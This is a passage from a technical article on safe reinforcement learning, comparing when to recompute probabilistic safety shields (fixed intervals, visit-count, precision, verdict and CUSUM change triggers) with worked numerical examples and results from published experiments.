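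The data can also come from a simulator or from records of earlier runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator, which needs to reproduce only the parts of the environment that matter for safety. If the simulator is wrong, more samples narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities. A total variation distance of 0.001 between simulator and reality can shift a safety probability by up to 0.1 over 100 steps, according to the bound for a changing environment. Records of earlier runs avoid this problem if the environment has not changed, but they contain no data on actions that the earlier policy never took.

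### How the loss shrinks with data

With enough data on every action, a robust shield costs little reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this for their shield with a violation budget. They compare the best policy that the shield allows with the best policy that keeps the risk of a violation over the whole run within p in the true environment. Suppose the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, and the program has solved the safety calculation exactly for the learned intervals. The difference in expected reward is then at most

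2B · ηL / (m + ηL)

where

- η is the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities of any action and those in its learned set;
- L is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the agent either violates the specification or reaches a part of the environment where it can no longer do so;
- m is a safety margin, the amount by which some policy keeps its risk below p even under the worst probabilities in the learned set.

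Soundness requires that the true probabilities lie in the learned set and that the learned model have exactly the same possible transitions as the real one. The theorem is about the best policy under the shield, which the agent still has to find.

The bound depends on the number of samples through η, which is at most the full width of the interval for an action with two outcomes. When ηL is small compared with m, the bound is roughly 2BηL/m and shrinks at the same rate as the intervals, so halving it takes four times as many trials of every action. If every count has doubled since the snapshot, recomputing the shield lowers the bound by about 29%, ignoring any change in m.

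The bound is too loose to predict the loss in practice. Take L = 20, m = 0.05 and an error probability of 0.00001 for each interval. With 20,000 trials of every action, the largest sample in the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the bound is still 93% of its maximum, 2B, which is the largest difference possible. Reducing it to 10% would take about 316 million trials of every action. In the experiments themselves, the rewards came close to those under a shield with full knowledge as the samples grew.

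Because η is the largest distance anywhere in the model, a single rarely sampled action can keep the bound near its maximum. The theorem is therefore useful when a simulator can sample every state and action, but it guarantees little when an agent gathers data only where its own shield allows.

### Algorithms that recompute after every episode

Research on constrained MDPs provides guarantees for agents that must learn from their own experience. In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode stays within a limit. If entering an unsafe state costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. The algorithms select whole policies instead of filtering single actions, but like a shield, they use a cautious set of options that they must recompute as data arrive.

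OptPess-LP, the first of two algorithms by Liu and colleagues, recomputes this set before every episode. It adds a penalty to each action's estimated cost to keep the agent safe, and a bonus to the action's estimated reward to encourage the agent to try actions with few trials. Both are inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose penalised cost is within the limit. The engineer must supply a baseline policy known to stay strictly below the limit, and the agent follows only this policy until the data are good enough to search for others.

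The unused part of the limit allows the agent to escape starvation. Suppose the baseline has a 2% risk of a violation, the limit is 10%, and nothing is known about a second policy, so its risk could be 100%. The agent can still choose the second policy at random in 8% of episodes, because the total risk is at most 0.92 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.0984. A shield that compares each action with θ separately does not allow this mixing, but the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does, because it restricts the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

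Bura and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE, uses the same ingredients but also chooses the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. This encourages exploration, and the penalty on cost is large enough to keep the chosen policy safe. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for cases where the cost of a strictly safe policy is known but the policy itself is not.

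| Algorithm | Must be given | Recomputes | Regret over K episodes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a strictly safe policy and its cost | every episode | grows with √K | none, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of a strictly safe policy | every episode | grows with √K | total stays below a fixed bound |
| DOPE | a strictly safe policy and its cost | every episode, after a baseline phase | grows with √K | none, with probability at least 1 − 5δ |

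Regret here is measured against the best safe policy, and the table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If regret grows with √K, running four times as many episodes doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per episode.

The constants depend heavily on the margin between the limit and the cost of the safe policy. All three regret bounds are inversely proportional to this margin, and in DOPE's guarantee, halving it quadruples the length of the baseline phase. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that the regret bound must depend on the margin for any algorithm whose violations grow more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes. The baseline policy is hard to avoid because, as *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) points out, the agent starts with no information about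 the environment.

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE and OptPess-LP on small problems, including a three-state ring and a media-streaming task with a 20-packet buffer, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Neither algorithm violated the limit. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to the predicted rate. OptPess-LP kept choosing the baseline policy for long stretches, and in the streaming task its regret was still growing linearly after DOPE's had slowed. Bura and colleagues designed DOPE, and Liu and colleagues published no experiments of their own, but the formula for OptPess-LP's penalty also implies a long stay on the baseline. With the streaming task's settings, δ = 0.01 and a planned run of a billion episodes, OptPess-LP would need about 41 million episodes before it could leave the baseline. The schedule cannot be the cause of this delay, because OptPess-LP recomputes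 after every episode.

The later algorithm in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) limits the use of the baseline more tightly. The agent returns to the safe policy only while its data on that policy are too uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows with the logarithm of K. The algorithm again guarantees zero violations with high probability.

Recomputing after every episode is practical for problems as small as the streaming task. The linear program in OptPess-LP has about one variable for each combination of state, action and step, which is 420 for that task. For a model the size of the Pacman benchmark, with a horizon of 100, it would have about 47 million variables, and OptPess-LP would have to solve it again for each episode. UCRL2, which has no safety limit, achieves square-root growth in regret while recomputing only when a visit count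 has doubled.

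## How well does a fixed interval work?

The simplest way to recompute less often than after every episode is to do it at a fixed interval. Every L steps, the program takes a snapshot, synthesizes a shield from it and switches to that shield, whether or not the data have changed much since the last snapshot. In T steps, it performs T/L syntheses. If each synthesis takes d steps, the old shield stays in force for those d steps, so staleness never exceeds L + d. An engineer can calculate both the number of syntheses and the staleness bound before the agent starts.

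A known limit on staleness is most useful when the environment drifts at a known rate. In the earlier drift example, a safety margin of 0.01 lasted 100 steps. If synthesis takes 20 steps, taking a snapshot every 80 steps keeps the shield within that margin, as long as each snapshot contains only recent data. In an unchanging environment, the interval mainly affects how long new data go unused.

### Lateness against computation

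In the earlier example, the action with a true risk of 0.05 becomes admissible at trial 1,060. If the interval is 500 trials of that action and we ignore synthesis time, the program takes snapshots at trials 500, 1,000 and 1,500. The first two contain too few trials, so the shield allows the action only from trial 1,500, which is 440 trials late. By trial 100,000, the program has recomputed the shield 200 times.

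By the earlier figures, recomputing the shield one trial late loses 15.2 in reward. One trial corresponds to 80 visits to the state, and on 76 of them the shield blocks an opportunity worth 0.2.

| Interval, in trials | Shield allows the action from trial | Lateness, in trials | Lost reward | Resyntheses by trial 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 40 | 608 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 440 | 6,688 | 200 |
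| 529 | 1,587 | 527 | 8,010 | 189 |
| 530 | 1,060 | 0 | 0 | 188 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 940 | 14,288 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,940 | 59,888 | 20 |

The interval of 530 does better than 529 only because its second snapshot happens to fall on trial 1,060. An engineer who doesn't know where the threshold lies can expect a lateness of about L/2 on average and L − 1 at worst.

Halving the interval therefore halves the expected lateness and doubles the computation. To find the best compromise, let c be the cost of one synthesis in the same units as reward. For this one action, the expected cost over T trials is

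expected cost = 15.2 · L/2 + c · T/L

which is lowest at L = √( cT / 7.6 ). With T = 100,000 and c = 19, the best interval is 500 trials, and lateness and computation each cost 3,800. If synthesis were four times as expensive, the best interval would double. If four such actions were due to become admissible during the run, it would halve.

The best interval under the formula depends on the length of the run, because the action crosses the threshold once but the program goes on recomputing until the end. In the example, 197 of the 200 resyntheses come after the shield has allowed the action. Between trials 500 and 1,000, the half-width of the interval around the estimate falls from 0.073 to 0.051. Between trials 99,500 and 100,000, it falls only from 0.00516 to 0.00515, yet the synthesis takes as much computation as the early one. When the environment doesn't change, a recomputation interval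 short enough for the start of learning wastes computation later.

The number of syntheses also affects the guarantee. If the engineer splits the error probability δ among 200 syntheses, the action becomes admissible only at trial 2,120, and with an interval of 500 the shield first allows it at trial 2,500. With the confidence sequence described earlier, the action becomes admissible at trial 1,278. The shield then allows it from trial 1,500, as before, so the stronger guarantee adds no delay in this case.

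Real programs count steps or episodes instead of trials, and there can be many more steps than trials. Suppose the agent visits the state on every tenth step and tries the blocked action on one visit in 80. An interval of 500 trials then lasts about 400,000 steps. With an interval of 500 steps, most intervals would include no new trial of the action.

### Early shields on a timetable

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) used a fixed interval for a shield that overrides traffic lights. The shield minimizes a long-run average penalty, which combines the imbalance between the queues at a crossing with a penalty for each override of the normal controller. It doesn't limit the probability of an accident. An out-of-date shield of this kind leads to longer queues, so the experiments are evidence about lost performance, not safety.

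The main simulation covers one crossing for 6,000 one-second steps. The controller gives each direction a green light for 20 seconds at a time. Traffic is evenly spread at first, but from step 500 one road carries 65% of the arriving cars, as might happen after an accident elsewhere. After a set-up period of 1,000 steps, the program computes a new shield every 500 steps. The shield designed for the old traffic therefore stays in use for 500 steps after the change.

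To follow the change, the program discounts old data. Each time it observes the outcome of an action in a state, it multiplies its counts for that state and action by a factor λ, then adds one to the count of the observed outcome. Pranger and colleagues set λ to 0.3. Once the initial counts have faded, the latest observation makes up 70% of the estimate, the one before it 21% and the one before that about 6%. The estimate is about as noisy as an average of two observations, which is too few for a safety shield. To match the precision of 1,060 equally weighted trials, λ would have to be about 0.998.

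The discount also depends on the number of trials, not elapsed time. If the agent stops trying an action, the old counts for it keep their weight, however much the traffic changes. This matters less at a crossing, where cars keep arriving whatever the shield does, than in an environment where a blocked action produces no data. Other values of λ made little difference to the waiting times, and Pranger and colleagues say a general conclusion would need more experiments.

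In this system, recomputation also served to enlarge the model. Queues have no fixed maximum length, so the program caps the number of waiting cars it represents on each road, starting at three. If a queue has exceeded its cap since the last shield, the program raises the cap before computing the next shield. In the run with the lowest penalty for overrides, the caps on the four roads reached 8, 7, 11 and 4 by step 4,500 and then stayed there. As the caps rose, the model grew from 512 states to 8,640.

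The rule lets a cap jump to the longest queue observed, but in the published results the cap on the busiest road rose by one car at each of the first eight rebuilds, from 3 to 11. If the real queue was growing faster than that, the fixed interval limited how quickly the model could catch up.

All the shields eventually cut waiting time "by orders of magnitude" compared with the unshielded controller. Those with a higher penalty for overrides rarely intervened at first and became effective only after several rebuilds. With every cap at three cars, the largest imbalance the model can represent is three, while the penalty for a single override is 5, 7 or 9, so an override is worthwhile only if its effect lasts several steps. As the caps rose, the model could represent the true imbalance, and the shields intervened more.

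*Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding* (Deixelberger, 2021), a master's thesis on the software behind these experiments, plots the waiting times on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000. The effect is large enough to see without a statistical test. However, the comparison is only with a controller that has no shield. Without results for a shield that is never updated, or for shorter or longer intervals, we can't separate the benefit of recomputing from the benefit of shielding. The best evidence that the updates themselves helped is the delayed improvement of the shields with heavily penalized overrides.

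In a second simulation, Pranger and colleagues used part of the Helsinki road network and placed a separate shield at each of six junctions. They blocked a stretch of highway from step 1,000 to step 6,000, which sent cars onto smaller roads. The shields again adapted and reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude. In a third simulation, shields that balanced the waiting times of buses made the buses faster and the other traffic slower. The paper also sketches a test for skipping unnecessary rebuilds, but the experiments used fixed intervals.

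Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, also recompute their shield in repeated rounds, but to prevent safety violations. Their agent starts without a model and explores the environment. The program then uses automata learning to infer an MDP of the safety-relevant parts of the environment from the recorded runs, and computes a shield from that MDP. The agent explores under the new shield, and the cycle repeats. They found that the shields improved as the learned models did.

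### A learned shield in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how long the interval should be. In their algorithm, the engineer chooses an update delay of u episodes. Every u episodes, starting at episode 0, the program estimates the transition probabilities from all the data so far and computes a new shield. On 5% of steps, the agent explores outside the shield. After each step, the program updates the agent's policy by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward of each action in each state.

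By default, the program estimates the probabilities with linearly updating intervals (LUI), a Bayesian method from Suilen and colleagues. It starts with a wide interval for each transition and gives that interval the weight of 5 to 10 earlier observations. If the new data agree with the interval, the program averages them with the interval's old endpoints, giving the endpoints the weight of 10 observations. If the data conflict with the interval, it can use the lower weight of 5 so that the data count for more.

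These intervals narrow much faster than Hoeffding's. Suppose the initial interval runs from nearly 0 to 1, and n trials of an action match its true risk of 0.05 exactly. The upper end of the interval is then

(10 + 0.05n) / (10 + n)

which falls to 0.10 after 180 trials instead of 1,060. In return, the engineer gives up the statistical guarantee. A shield based on LUI can change a great deal after relatively little experience, which makes the timing of its early updates more important.

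The five environments differ in size and in the kind of risk the agent faces.

| Environment | States | Task | Source of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a passing plane | The other plane changes altitude at random, and commands sometimes fail |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal | The agent may slip towards the predator, more often when close to it |
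| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals with different rewards | The agent may slip into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose one of two roads and follow it for 100 steps | The more rewarding road may lead to an unsafe state |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit a series of checkpoints near a gravity well | The pull is stronger near the well, and later checkpoints are riskier |

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations, running each 100 times. They compared the learned shield with no shield and with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities.

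With the default delay of 1,000 episodes, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle in most environments. Before the first update, the shield relied mostly on its fallback. After one or two updates, most decisions used the normal threshold in every environment except aircraft. Aircraft took longer because its danger comes from a moving opponent, which requires more data than a fixed obstacle. Shields based on Hoeffding's intervals sometimes kept relying mostly on the fallback because their estimates stayed too imprecise.

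In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the reward dropped after the first update and then recovered over time. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the new shield effectively puts the agent in a different environment, and its policy then adapts. Later updates disturbed the reward less, and the learned probabilities also changed most at the first update. After that, the average error over the whole model fell little, partly because the average includes many states that the agent rarely visits.

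To test the effect of exploring outside the shield, Brorholt and colleagues ran a variant in which the shield restricted even the random actions. The agent then stopped trying new actions once it had an allowed route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in antlion and gravity the agent missed more rewarding ones. The results for different update delays therefore apply to an agent that can still collect data on blocked actions.

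The results also depend on the horizon, and no update schedule can make up for one that is too short to include the danger. In crossroads, shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer did nothing to stop the agent from choosing the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, 0.0% were unsafe. In gravity, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward also fell, from 24.61 to 1.24.

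### Delays from 250 to 2,000 episodes

Brorholt and colleagues then varied the update delay and kept the other settings at their defaults. Each cell below gives the average reward of the final policy, followed by the probability that an episode under that policy is unsafe.

| Environment | Delay of 250 episodes | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.81; 7.8% | 14.72; 7.0% |
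| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.17; 3.7% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 54.40; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 11.02; 3.5% | 12.92; 8.2% |

Shorter delays did not reliably lead to better policies. In antlion, the final policies with delays of 250 and 500 episodes had lower average reward and a higher share of unsafe episodes than those with longer delays. Increasing the delay from 500 to 1,000 episodes raised the average reward from −10.46 to 5.27 and cut the share of unsafe episodes from 11.0% to 4.5%. The further rise in reward to 6.17 may be noise, because antlion's reward varied by about as much in the horizon experiment without a clear pattern.

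In aircraft, waiting longer between recomputations made the final policy safer but slightly reduced its reward. As the interval increased from 250 to 2,000 episodes, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 12.9% to 7.0% and the reward fell from 14.94 to 14.72.

In Gravity, longer delays raised the reward from −2.32 to 12.92, but also raised the share of unsafe episodes from 0.0% to 8.2%. That share can exceed the default risk threshold of 5% because the threshold applies to single decisions, not whole runs. The longest delay came closest to the oracle's reward of 19.86, but its policies were less safe than the oracle's, which were unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. A delay of 1,500 episodes gave nearly as much reward as 2,000, with less than half the share of unsafe episodes.

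Sinkholes was the only environment where a short delay clearly helped. The reward was highest, at 84.78, with a delay of 500 episodes, and was below 58 with every delay of 1,000 or more. Its goals are far apart, like the checkpoints in gravity, so the result depends heavily on which route the agent happens to discover. The delay had no effect in Crossroads. The agent makes one important choice there, and with a horizon of 100 the shield steered it to the safe road in every configuration.

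Brorholt and colleagues conclude that the delay can matter a great deal, but that no single value is best across the environments. One reason may be that an episode is a poor unit for comparing environments. An aircraft episode ends after 20 steps, so 1,000 episodes provide at most 20,000 observations, or about 12 per state. In crossroads, 1,000 episodes of about 100 steps provide nearly 500 per state, so the same delay yields about 40 times as much data per state. The agent doesn't visit all states equally, but even after correcting for that, 1,000 episodes would not provide the same amount of evidence in every environment.

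These scores measure only the final policy. They exclude violations during training, although limiting those violations is one of the main reasons to shield an agent that is still learning. A long delay could produce a good final policy after many violations during training. The experiment also tested only fixed delays, so it can't show how they compare with a change trigger or a doubling rule. The published averages for the different delays have no error bars, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

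### Why more frequent updates can do harm

The update delay determines how long the first shield stays in force. The program computes this shield before it has any data, when nearly every action with an uncertain outcome looks equally dangerous in the worst case. Because the fallback allows every action close to the best available, the first shield should let the agent try almost anything. This relatively free period lasts eight times as long with a delay of 2,000 episodes as with a delay of 250.

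Ending that period early can leave the agent with few options. Suppose a state has two actions, A and B, both with a true risk of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.10. At first the shield allows both, but the agent happens to prefer A, and after 250 visits it has tried A 200 times and B 50 times. If the data match the true risk, LUI gives A a highest plausible risk of 0.095 and B one of 0.208, so a shield computed at this point allows A and blocks B.

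From then on, the agent tries B only when it explores at random. With two actions, this happens on 2.5% of visits. B needs another 130 trials to meet the threshold, which takes about 5,200 visits. Recomputing at visit 250 therefore keeps B blocked until about visit 5,450, even if the program recomputes after every later visit. If the program had waited until visit 1,000, the agent would have tried B 200 times, and the first shield computed from data would have allowed both actions.

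This is one plausible explanation for the poor rewards at short delays in antlion and gravity. It fits Brorholt and colleagues' observation that robust shields can keep the agent on the first route it explores well. The final policy is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't show how many accidents happened during training. If B's true risk were 0.5 instead of 0.05, an agent that waited from visit 250 to visit 1,000 for an update would try B another 150 times and have about 75 accidents. With the early shield, it would try B about 19 times in the same period and have nine or ten accidents. The early update protects the agent during training whether or not it classifies B correctly.

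Changing the shield also disturbs the agent's policy. Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from the rewards the agent expects afterwards, and those expectations may rely on actions that the new shield blocks. Brorholt and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.1, so each trial of an action removes a tenth of the error in its estimated value if the correct value stays fixed. Removing 90% of the error takes 22 trials, and the correction then has to spread back to earlier states. If the shield is updated again before this finishes, the agent has to start adapting again.

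The timing of the final evaluation may add to the effect. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the length Brorholt and colleagues used to map the agent's exploration in antlion, a delay of 250 puts the last update at episode 9,750. The policy then has only 250 episodes to adapt before the evaluation, compared with 2,000 episodes if the delay is 2,000. However, successive shields may differ so little this late in the run that the extra time hardly matters.

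The published results don't show which explanation is right, because a single number, u, sets both the length of the first interval and the frequency of all later updates. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the first update at episode 1,000 and varying only the later ones. If short intervals still did badly, repeated disturbance would be the more likely cause. If the differences disappeared, the length of the first interval would explain them.

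Frequent recomputation is not always harmful. Heck and colleagues update their shield after every episode, using an exact model and a growing record of the actions the agent has attempted. The shield blocks an action the first time the agent proposes it, even if it would have been safe to allow, and can permit it from the next episode at the earliest. Even so, shields built during operation allowed nearly as much as shields built in advance from logged runs. In a drone-delivery task with a risk limit of 0.05, a reward-seeking agent could take 25.4% of actions under shields built during operation and 25.9% under those built in advance. With a limit of 0.2, the gap was wider, at 53.8% against 65.6%.

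In the drone task, the program handled about 700 shield queries per second, including the time spent on these updates. Updates become rarer as the agent proposes fewer actions that the shield has not yet evaluated. Because the model is exact and each update either adds a permission or leaves the shield unchanged, the agent never loses an option it had in an earlier episode. A shield computed from a learned model, however, can withdraw permissions, including those the agent needs to collect the data that would restore them.

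## Which changes in the data should trigger a recomputation?

In the running example, a fixed interval of 500 trials led to 200 resyntheses, 197 of them after the shield had already allowed the action. A change trigger is meant to avoid this waste. After every step, the program runs a quick test on its logged data and, if the test fires, takes a snapshot and computes a new shield. The test can be based on visit counts, the precision of the estimates, the shield's verdicts, the behaviour of the environment or the structure of the model.

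### New visits

The simplest test triggers a recomputation when some state-action pair has gained m new visits since the last snapshot. It requires one comparison per step. With a single action and m = 500, it is the same as the fixed interval of 500 trials.

The two rules differ when there are many pairs. The trigger fires every 500 steps if the agent keeps repeating one action, but only after about 50,000 steps if the agent spreads its steps evenly over 100 pairs, because no pair gains enough evidence to matter before then.

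That second case is a common way for it to misfire. Suppose the agent in the running example takes the safe action whenever it isn't exploring. The safe action then accounts for about 96% of the visits to the state, so it gains 500 trials in about 520 visits, while the agent tries the blocked action only six or seven times. By the time the blocked action reaches trial 1,060, the program has recomputed the shield about 163 times without changing a verdict.

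The engineer could count only trials of blocked actions, but the shield would be slow to react when an allowed action turns out to be risky. The engineer could instead let the required number of new visits grow with the old count, as the doubling rule does.

### Narrower intervals

Five hundred new trials narrow an interval far more at the start of a run than at the end, so a trigger on precision fires when an interval has narrowed by a set fraction since the snapshot.

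Hoeffding's half-width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so narrowing it by 20% takes 1/0.8² = 1.5625 times as many trials. If the program computes its first shield after one trial, the trigger fires at trials 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, eventually reaching 677, 1,058 and 1,654. The action needs 1,060 trials to be unblocked, so the recomputation at trial 1,058 is two trials too early, and the action stays blocked until trial 1,654. This delay of 594 trials reduces reward by 9,029.

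This is close to the worst case, because the lateness can never exceed about 56% of the threshold. By trial 100,000, the program has computed 25 shields, including the first. A fixed interval with the same amount of computation would be 4,000 trials long, and the shield would allow the action 2,940 trials late. Recomputing at every 10% of narrowing doubles the number of shields to 50 and limits the lateness to about 23% of the threshold. In the example, the action then becomes available at trial 1,163.

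The test takes as little computation as counting, because the program can store the count at which each pair will next trigger a recomputation. But if the engineer splits the error probability δ over the 25 syntheses, the action becomes admissible only at trial 1,704. The recomputation at trial 1,654 is then too early to admit it, and the action has to wait for the next one at trial 2,585. With the confidence sequence from earlier, the action becomes admissible at trial 1,278, so the recomputation at trial 1,654 admits it.

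This kind of trigger does not depend on outcomes, because the width of Hoeffding's interval depends only on the count. Suppose the shield allows the action at trial 1,654 and the action fails every time after that. The interval keeps narrowing at the same rate as it would without the failures, and an agent that keeps choosing the action has 931 accidents before the next recomputation. The trigger also fires for actions whose verdict is no longer in doubt. Nine of the 25 shields are computed after the action has been allowed.

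### A changed verdict

A new shield is useful only if it changes a verdict, so the program can check for that directly. For a robust shield, the trigger fires when the upper end of an action's interval crosses θ. In the example this happens at trial 1,060, so the action is not late and one synthesis is enough.

| Trigger | Shield allows the action from trial | Lateness, in trials | Lost reward | Shields by trial 100,000 |
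|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 new trials | 1,500 | 440 | 6,688 | 200 |
| Interval 20% narrower | 1,654 | 594 | 9,029 | 25 |
| Interval 10% narrower | 1,163 | 103 | 1,566 | 50 |
| Upper end crosses θ | 1,060 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is better than real data would give, because the example fixes the estimate at the true value. Near trial 1,060, one bad outcome raises the upper end of the interval by about 0.0009, and it takes about a dozen safe outcomes to bring it back down. The upper end can therefore cross θ several times, and the trigger fires at each crossing. The trigger also tends to fire after a lucky run, when an ordinary confidence interval is least trustworthy. A confidence sequence solves both problems if the program keeps the overlap of all the intervals so far, but the trigger then fires at trial 1,278 instead of 1,060.

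The test in the example takes little computation only because the danger is one step away, and longer horizons are harder to handle. Suppose instead that an action leads to a junction with a known probability of 0.5 and otherwise to safety, and that the best action at the junction has a true risk of 0.05. The first action meets the threshold of 0.10 once the highest plausible risk at the junction is at most 0.20, which takes 118 trials there. If the agent reaches the junction by other routes, it can collect all 118 without ever trying the first action, so a test on that action's own interval would never fire.

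To catch every such case, the program would have to carry each new observation back through the model, which is most of the work of a synthesis. Software engineers who check the reliability of running systems face a similar difficulty. In *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011) warn that traditional tools cannot simply be applied at run time. In *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2012) propose incremental methods and implement them in an extension of PRISM, a standard tool. Both papers are about verifying a system, which differs somewhat from computing a shield.

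A partial test that needs less computation is to perform one backward step of the calculation for the action just tried, using the stored safety probabilities of the next states. With a horizon of 100, this means updating 100 numbers. If the intervals can only shrink, the stored probabilities are conservative, so any action that passes this test would also pass in a full synthesis. The test may admit an action later than a full synthesis would, because new information from the junction moves back only one step at a time, as the agent revisits the states along the way.

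### How much a policy's values have changed

A trigger that fires only when a verdict changes treats rarely and frequently visited states alike. Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, use visit counts to help decide when to replace a policy. Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning with no safety limit. The agent follows a frozen table of action values, while the program updates a second table after every step.

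Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so no action can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The estimates start at this maximum and can only fall. For each state-action pair, the program stores the estimate from the last time that pair triggered an update of the frozen table. At every visit to the pair, it adds to a running total how far the current estimate has fallen below the stored one. When the total exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the program updates the frozen table at the next step and resets that pair's total.

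With γ = 0.99, the total has to exceed 100. If an estimate has dropped by 20 and stays there, the trigger fires on the sixth visit; if it has dropped by 0.5, the trigger fires on the 201st. Large errors therefore cause a switch after a few visits, while small ones cause one only if the agent keeps encountering them.

Ji and Li designed this rule as an alternative to schedules that wait exponentially longer between policy changes. Late in a run, such a schedule can leave an old policy in place despite a large recent change in the estimates. This is especially harmful when the environment never resets, because a bad action can affect everything that follows. Switching too often is also harmful, because each switch disturbs the agent's path and slows learning. Ji and Li prove that their rule balances these two harms well enough for regret to grow with the square root of the number of steps,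 up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. For long runs, their bound on the number of switches grows with the fourth root of the number of steps, so a run 16 times as long can have about twice as many switches. Under the exponential schedules, the number of switches grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

A shield could use the same idea by adding up the reward lost to outdated blocks and recomputing when the total reaches the cost of a synthesis. With the earlier cost of 19 and a gap of 0.2, this takes 95 blocked opportunities, or about 100 visits, which is little more than one trial after the threshold. But the program would need to identify which blocks are outdated and estimate how much reward each one loses. A shield's verdicts have to be computed, unlike Q-learning's value estimates, which are a by-product of learning.

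### A changed environment

The triggers so far test whether there is enough evidence, assuming the true probabilities stay the same. If the probabilities change, old trials become misleading, and the program needs to test whether recent outcomes still fit the earlier ones. This test cannot replace the other triggers. The environment in the running example never changes, so a perfect change detector would never fire, and if it were the only trigger, the action would stay blocked forever.

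The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Suppose the shield allows an action with a risk of 0.05, and the engineer wants to know if the risk rises to 0.15. A bad outcome is three times as likely under the higher risk as under the lower one, and a safe outcome is about 0.89 times as likely. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios, which are 1.10 and −0.11. Multiplying by about nine and rounding gives a simple scoring rule:

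1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Add 10 for a bad outcome and subtract 1 for a safe one.
3. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0.
4. Fire when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 30, twelve trials might go like this:

| Trials | Outcome | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | safe | 0 |
| 3 | bad | 10 |
| 4–6 | safe | 7 |
| 7 | bad | 17 |
| 8–9 | safe | 15 |
| 10 | bad | 25 |
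| 11 | safe | 24 |
| 12 | bad | 34, so the trigger fires |

While the risk is 0.05, the score tends to fall by 0.45 per trial and stays near 0. Once the risk is 0.15, the score tends to rise by 0.65 per trial. Because the score cannot go below 0, a long safe history doesn't delay the alarm. The last trial with a score of 0 also gives an estimate of when the change happened, here just after trial 2.

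The engineer has to choose the threshold. A low one catches a change quickly but also fires when nothing has changed. For the scoring rule above, the averages are:

| Threshold | Trials until a false alarm, if the risk stays at 0.05 | Trials until detection, if the risk rises to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 680 | 39 |
| 60 | 19,400 | 85 |
| 90 | 499,000 | 131 |

Each extra 30 points adds about 46 trials to the delay and makes false alarms more than 25 times rarer. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this trade-off a central problem in designing such tests. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) notes that no test can minimize the expected delay for every possible time of change while keeping false alarms below a given rate. The statistician Gary Lorden therefore judged tests by their worst-case delay. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), CUSUM becomes optimal by that measure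 as the permitted rate of false alarms approaches zero.

For a shield, the data lost to a false alarm may matter more than the wasted computing time. After an alarm, the program has to discard the old trials, or the new shield will hardly differ from the old one. With 10,000 old trials at a risk of 0.05, another 85 at 0.15 move the estimate only to 0.051. But if the alarm was false, the discarded data was good, and a robust shield blocks the action until the agent has collected another 1,060 trials. At the earlier rates, this reduces the reward by 16,112, compared with 19 for the synthesis. Raising the threshold from 60 to 90 would avoid most of these losses but lead to about seven more unsafe outcomes each time the risk really rises.

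CUSUM needs one addition and one comparison per step, even with thousands of state-action pairs, because each step changes only one score. For the same reason, more pairs do not increase the number of false alarms per step, but they increase the delay. If the agent visits 1,000 pairs equally often, 85 trials of one pair take 85,000 steps. The scoring rule also misses small changes, such as a rise in risk from 0.05 to 0.08, because the score still tends to fall. Missing such a rise is harmless for a one-step risk with θ at 0.10, but many small increases can add up over a long horizon.

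### Change detection for shields and interval models

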